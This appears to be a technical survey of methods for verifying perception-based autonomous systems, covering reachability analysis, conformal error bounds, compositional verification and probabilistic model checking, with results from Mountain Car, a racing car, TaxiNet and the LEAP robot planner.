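Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates, step by step, a set that contains every state that could follow. Suppose a robot drives towards a fridge and should stop 15 cm in front of it. Let $x_k$ be its distance from the stopping point. At each step, the robot drives half of the distance that it estimates is left:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,(x_k + v_k) = 0.5\,x_k - 0.5\,v_k$$

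The robot starts between 0.9 and 1.1 m from the stopping point, and its estimate of that distance is off by at most 10 cm. After one step, it is at least $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.40$ m away and at most $0.5 \times 1.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.60$ m. After two steps, the range is 0.15 to 0.35 m. The range eventually settles within 10 cm of the stopping point on either side, so the robot never touches the fridge. If the error could be 20 cm, the range would extend 20 cm past the stopping point, and the analysis could no longer rule out a collision.

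For more complicated systems, programs compute sets that are somewhat too large, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose a program stores separate ranges for the first step, 0.9 to 1.1 m for the position and 0.8 to 1.2 m for the estimate. It must then allow for the smallest position occurring with the largest estimate, which is impossible here. After one step, the computed position range is 0.3 to 0.7 m, twice as wide as necessary. After ten steps, it is 23 m wide. Better tools use Taylor models, which describe each set with a polynomial and a small error range. The polynomial preserves most of the link between position and estimate.

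### Error budgets over time

The bound on the perception error has to hold at every step of a run. The simplest method divides the permitted error rate among the steps. A permitted rate of 5% over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 recorded runs for calibration. With exactly 1,999, the bound for each step is the largest error in any run at that step.

Engineers can instead score each run by its worst error. Then 19 runs are enough for a 5% budget, but the moment when perception is worst sets the bound for the whole run. A method that Matthew Cleaveland and others proposed in 2024 gives each time step its own weight, so the bound is loose only at times when errors tend to be large. This works well if the difficult moment comes at about the same time in every run.

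### Bounds that depend on where the robot is

Perception errors often depend more on place than on time. For example, a laser scanner may be less accurate near a corner, regardless of when the vehicle reaches it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into box-shaped regions and calculates a separate error bound for each. A run's score for a region is its largest perception error while in that region. The regions share the error budget. If seven regions split a 5% budget equally, each needs only 139 runs that pass through it.

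A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries of the regions and each region's share of the budget. It starts with 1,000 random candidates, keeps the better half, and refills the population by combining and randomly changing the survivors. It repeats this 100 times. A candidate scores well if its bounds are tight in regions that the vehicle visits often and early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow. Geng and colleagues chose the regions with one group of runs and calculated the bounds with another. Using the same runs for both could have made the bounds too tight.

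Regions also create extra work when a reachable set straddles a boundary, because the program has to follow each part separately and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches. Above the limit, the program groups sets with nearby midpoints and replaces each group with one set that contains them all. The new sets still include any dangerous state the old ones did, but they are larger.

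**Mountain Car.** In this standard simulation, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. One neural network estimates its position from images, and another controls it. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and kept half of them for testing. The table adds up the widths of the reachable sets over all steps, on a track 1.8 units long:

| Method | Total width | Widest set | Computing time | Test runs within the error bounds |
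|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, best of four settings | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| 2 regions | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96 hours | 95.2% |
| 4 regions | 5.254 | 0.166 | 111 hours | 95.2% |
| 7 regions | 4.362 | 0.114 | 283 hours | 94.8% |

Seven regions reduced the total width by 21% but took almost six times as long. The hours are probably sums over 200 parallel runs of the program, each covering a slice of starting positions 0.0001 wide. If so, the analysis with seven regions took about an hour and a half on 200 processors. Together, the slices cover only a fifth of the range of starting positions in the recorded runs.

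Geng and colleagues blurred the images to imitate a change in conditions after the network's training. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

The second study used a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. The sets now have an area, and the analysis also gives a minimum distance that the car is guaranteed to keep from the walls if its errors stay within the bounds.

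| Method | Total area | Distance from walls | Computing time | Test runs within the error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, smallest area | 2.469 m² | 19.8 cm | 196 hours | 94.6% |
| 4 regions | 2.596 m² | 16.6 cm | 226 hours | 97.1% |
| 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 hours | 97.5% |

The gain here is tiny, at 0.5% of the area and about 1 cm of distance. Nine regions achieved this gain with higher coverage, so bounds closer to the 95% target might have given smaller sets. Most branches came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. With a limit of 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed only 9 cm. Raising the limit to 100 increased the time to 109 hours and the guaranteed distance to 21 cm. Raising it to 500 tripled the time without increasing the distance.

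An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), covered only Mountain Car. It gave every region the same share of the error budget and dropped a branch only if another branch contained it completely. Unequal shares reduced the total size by less than 4% in every comparison. The position of the boundaries had a larger effect. In the February version, the widest set was 0.203 with seven equal regions and 0.115 with seven optimised ones.

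The advantage over the time-based method also shrank between the two versions. In the February version, the widest set was about half as wide as with the time-based method. In the later version, which covered more settings for the time-based method, it was only about a third narrower.

Counting crashes would give a stronger statement from the same data. If none of 1,500 recorded runs hits a wall, the crash rate is below 0.2% with 95% confidence, while the reachable sets cover only 95% of runs. The analysis also doesn't make rare failures easier to exclude. An error budget of 1 in 10,000, split equally over seven regions, would require 69,999 runs, more than twice as many as plain testing. The analysis does prove that any errors within the bounds are harmless from every starting point it covers. If engineers replace the scanner, they can keep the reachable sets and check only whether the new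 scanner's errors stay within the old bounds.

### Verifying the parts separately

Computer scientists call this division assume-guarantee reasoning. One proof shows that the robot is safe if the perception error stays below a limit, and separate evidence shows that the error stays below that limit. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the system at the same point, with the controller and the dynamics on one side and the sensor and the perception network on the other.

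The main difficulty, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), is finding suitable assumptions. Working backwards is easy in the fridge example, because any error limit below 15 cm keeps the robot off the door. The right limit for each part is much less obvious when many parts interact.

If the network breaks the limit even once, the proof no longer applies, although the error may be harmless. For example, if the network made a single 20 cm error while the robot stood exactly at its stopping point, the robot would move only 10 cm forward. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out that such contracts can't measure how safe a system is when a part fails to meet them.

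### Calculating with error rates

Probabilistic model checking can give a number in such cases. It treats the robot as a system that jumps between a limited number of states with known probabilities, and calculates the chance of reaching a bad one. Perception enters through a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reported state $y$ when the true state was $s$. If $C(s,y)$ is that count, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

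$$P(s \to s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,h(y)) = s'} \frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s,y')}$$

where $h(y)$ is the controller's response to the report and $f$ gives the state that follows. For example, if the network reports "too far left" in 10 of 100 images of an aircraft that is on the centreline, the aircraft wrongly steers right 10% of the time.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applied this method to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway, using 11,108 test images. Watson and colleagues then separated bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet judged the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table shows the calculated chance of straying too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps:

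| Light in the two stretches | Chance of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high in good light and much too low in the dark. Watson and colleagues analyze each kind of stretch once and then combine the results in any order, so a long route takes little extra time to analyze. They also prove a general limit for routes unknown in advance. If each stretch has at most a 1% chance of failure under certain starting conditions, and those conditions hold again at the end of the stretch, the chance of failure over 50 stretches is at most 39.5%.

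The calculation treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent given the true state, so it can understate the risk from a reflection that stays in view for several frames.

The error rates are also only estimates, so Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each rate with an interval. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins, calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin, and widen it to allow for variation in the rate within the bin. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest possible chance of a collision.

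Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on a simulated emergency-braking system with the object detector YOLO11. The car approached a parked car at 20 m/s from 50 m away and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The calculated range contained the observed crash rate and its margin of error for every bin width they tried. Models that used the measured detection rates without intervals never gave a range that contained the true crash rate. Using intervals makes the result less precise, and in a simpler test they found their bounds "quite conservative" with wide bins.

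### What the proofs take for granted

Geng and colleagues assume they know exactly how the vehicle responds to each command. Two studies relax this assumption. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a simple model of the dynamics to data and uses conformal prediction to bound its forecast errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also bounds the errors of a learned model, either step by step or with the time-based method. Both approaches depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

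The controller must also stay fixed, because a new one can take the vehicle to different places and so break exchangeability. Many robots get software updates far too often for anyone to record thousands of new labelled runs after each one.

Finally, the robot's operating conditions have to match those during calibration. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers a way to measure whether this assumption holds. They record runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the old model's intervals. They might find, for example, a 90% chance that the old model fits, in which case the robot is safe at least 95% of the time. Engineers still need the true states for the new runs, so a robot can't do this alone when the weather changes.

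### From one vehicle to a room full of objects

In all these studies, perception estimates one or two numbers or detects a single obstacle, but a household robot has to deal with many objects and the relations between them. Zheng and colleagues propose using scene graphs to pass assumptions and uncertainty from one verified module to the next, but they describe this as a research direction. Wu and Yu's bound on extra looks doesn't show whether the robot's actions are safe.

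*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to verifying the whole loop. It has a language model write Lean code that describes which actions would be valid for a task. Lean is a programming language that can also check proofs. Uncertain quantities are expressed as intervals, such as 0.32 to 0.40 kg for the mass of a cup. A solver proposes an action, and a checker accepts it only if it meets every requirement for all values in the intervals.

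LEAP can handle scenes with several objects. On a real robot, it completed 13 of 15 attempts to put a ball in a bowl and the bowl on a plate, compared with 5 of 15 when GPT-6 Astra chose the movements directly. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-arm tasks, it succeeded in 73.8% of 420 attempts. In that test, the robot carried out only plans with a formal proof, so in the other 26% of attempts, either it found no acceptable plan or its proven plans didn't complete the task.

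The proof doesn't show that the intervals contain the true values. The language model sets their widths without calibration data to support the choice. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the robot can hold an empty cup by its rim, handle or side, but a full one only by its side. If the robot misclassifies a full cup as empty, Lean could correctly prove that a rim grasp is valid for the cup described in the model, and the real cup could still tip over.

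Conformal prediction could supply intervals with known coverage, for example by scoring each scene by its worst error. But the methods that work for a racing car don't extend easily to symbolic states. Dividing each dimension into four parts gives 16 regions for one object on a floor, but about a trillion for ten objects. A confusion matrix for thirty predicates would have more than a billion rows, and each row would need its own labelled images.

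Merging branches is also less useful with symbols. Two slightly different positions of a car fit into one slightly larger set. But if the milk is on the top shelf in one branch and on the bottom shelf in another, a box around both positions also includes the space between them, which doesn't help plan the next grasp. The program would have to keep such branches separate. If every branch meets five new undecided predicates at each step, there can be more than a million branches after four steps.
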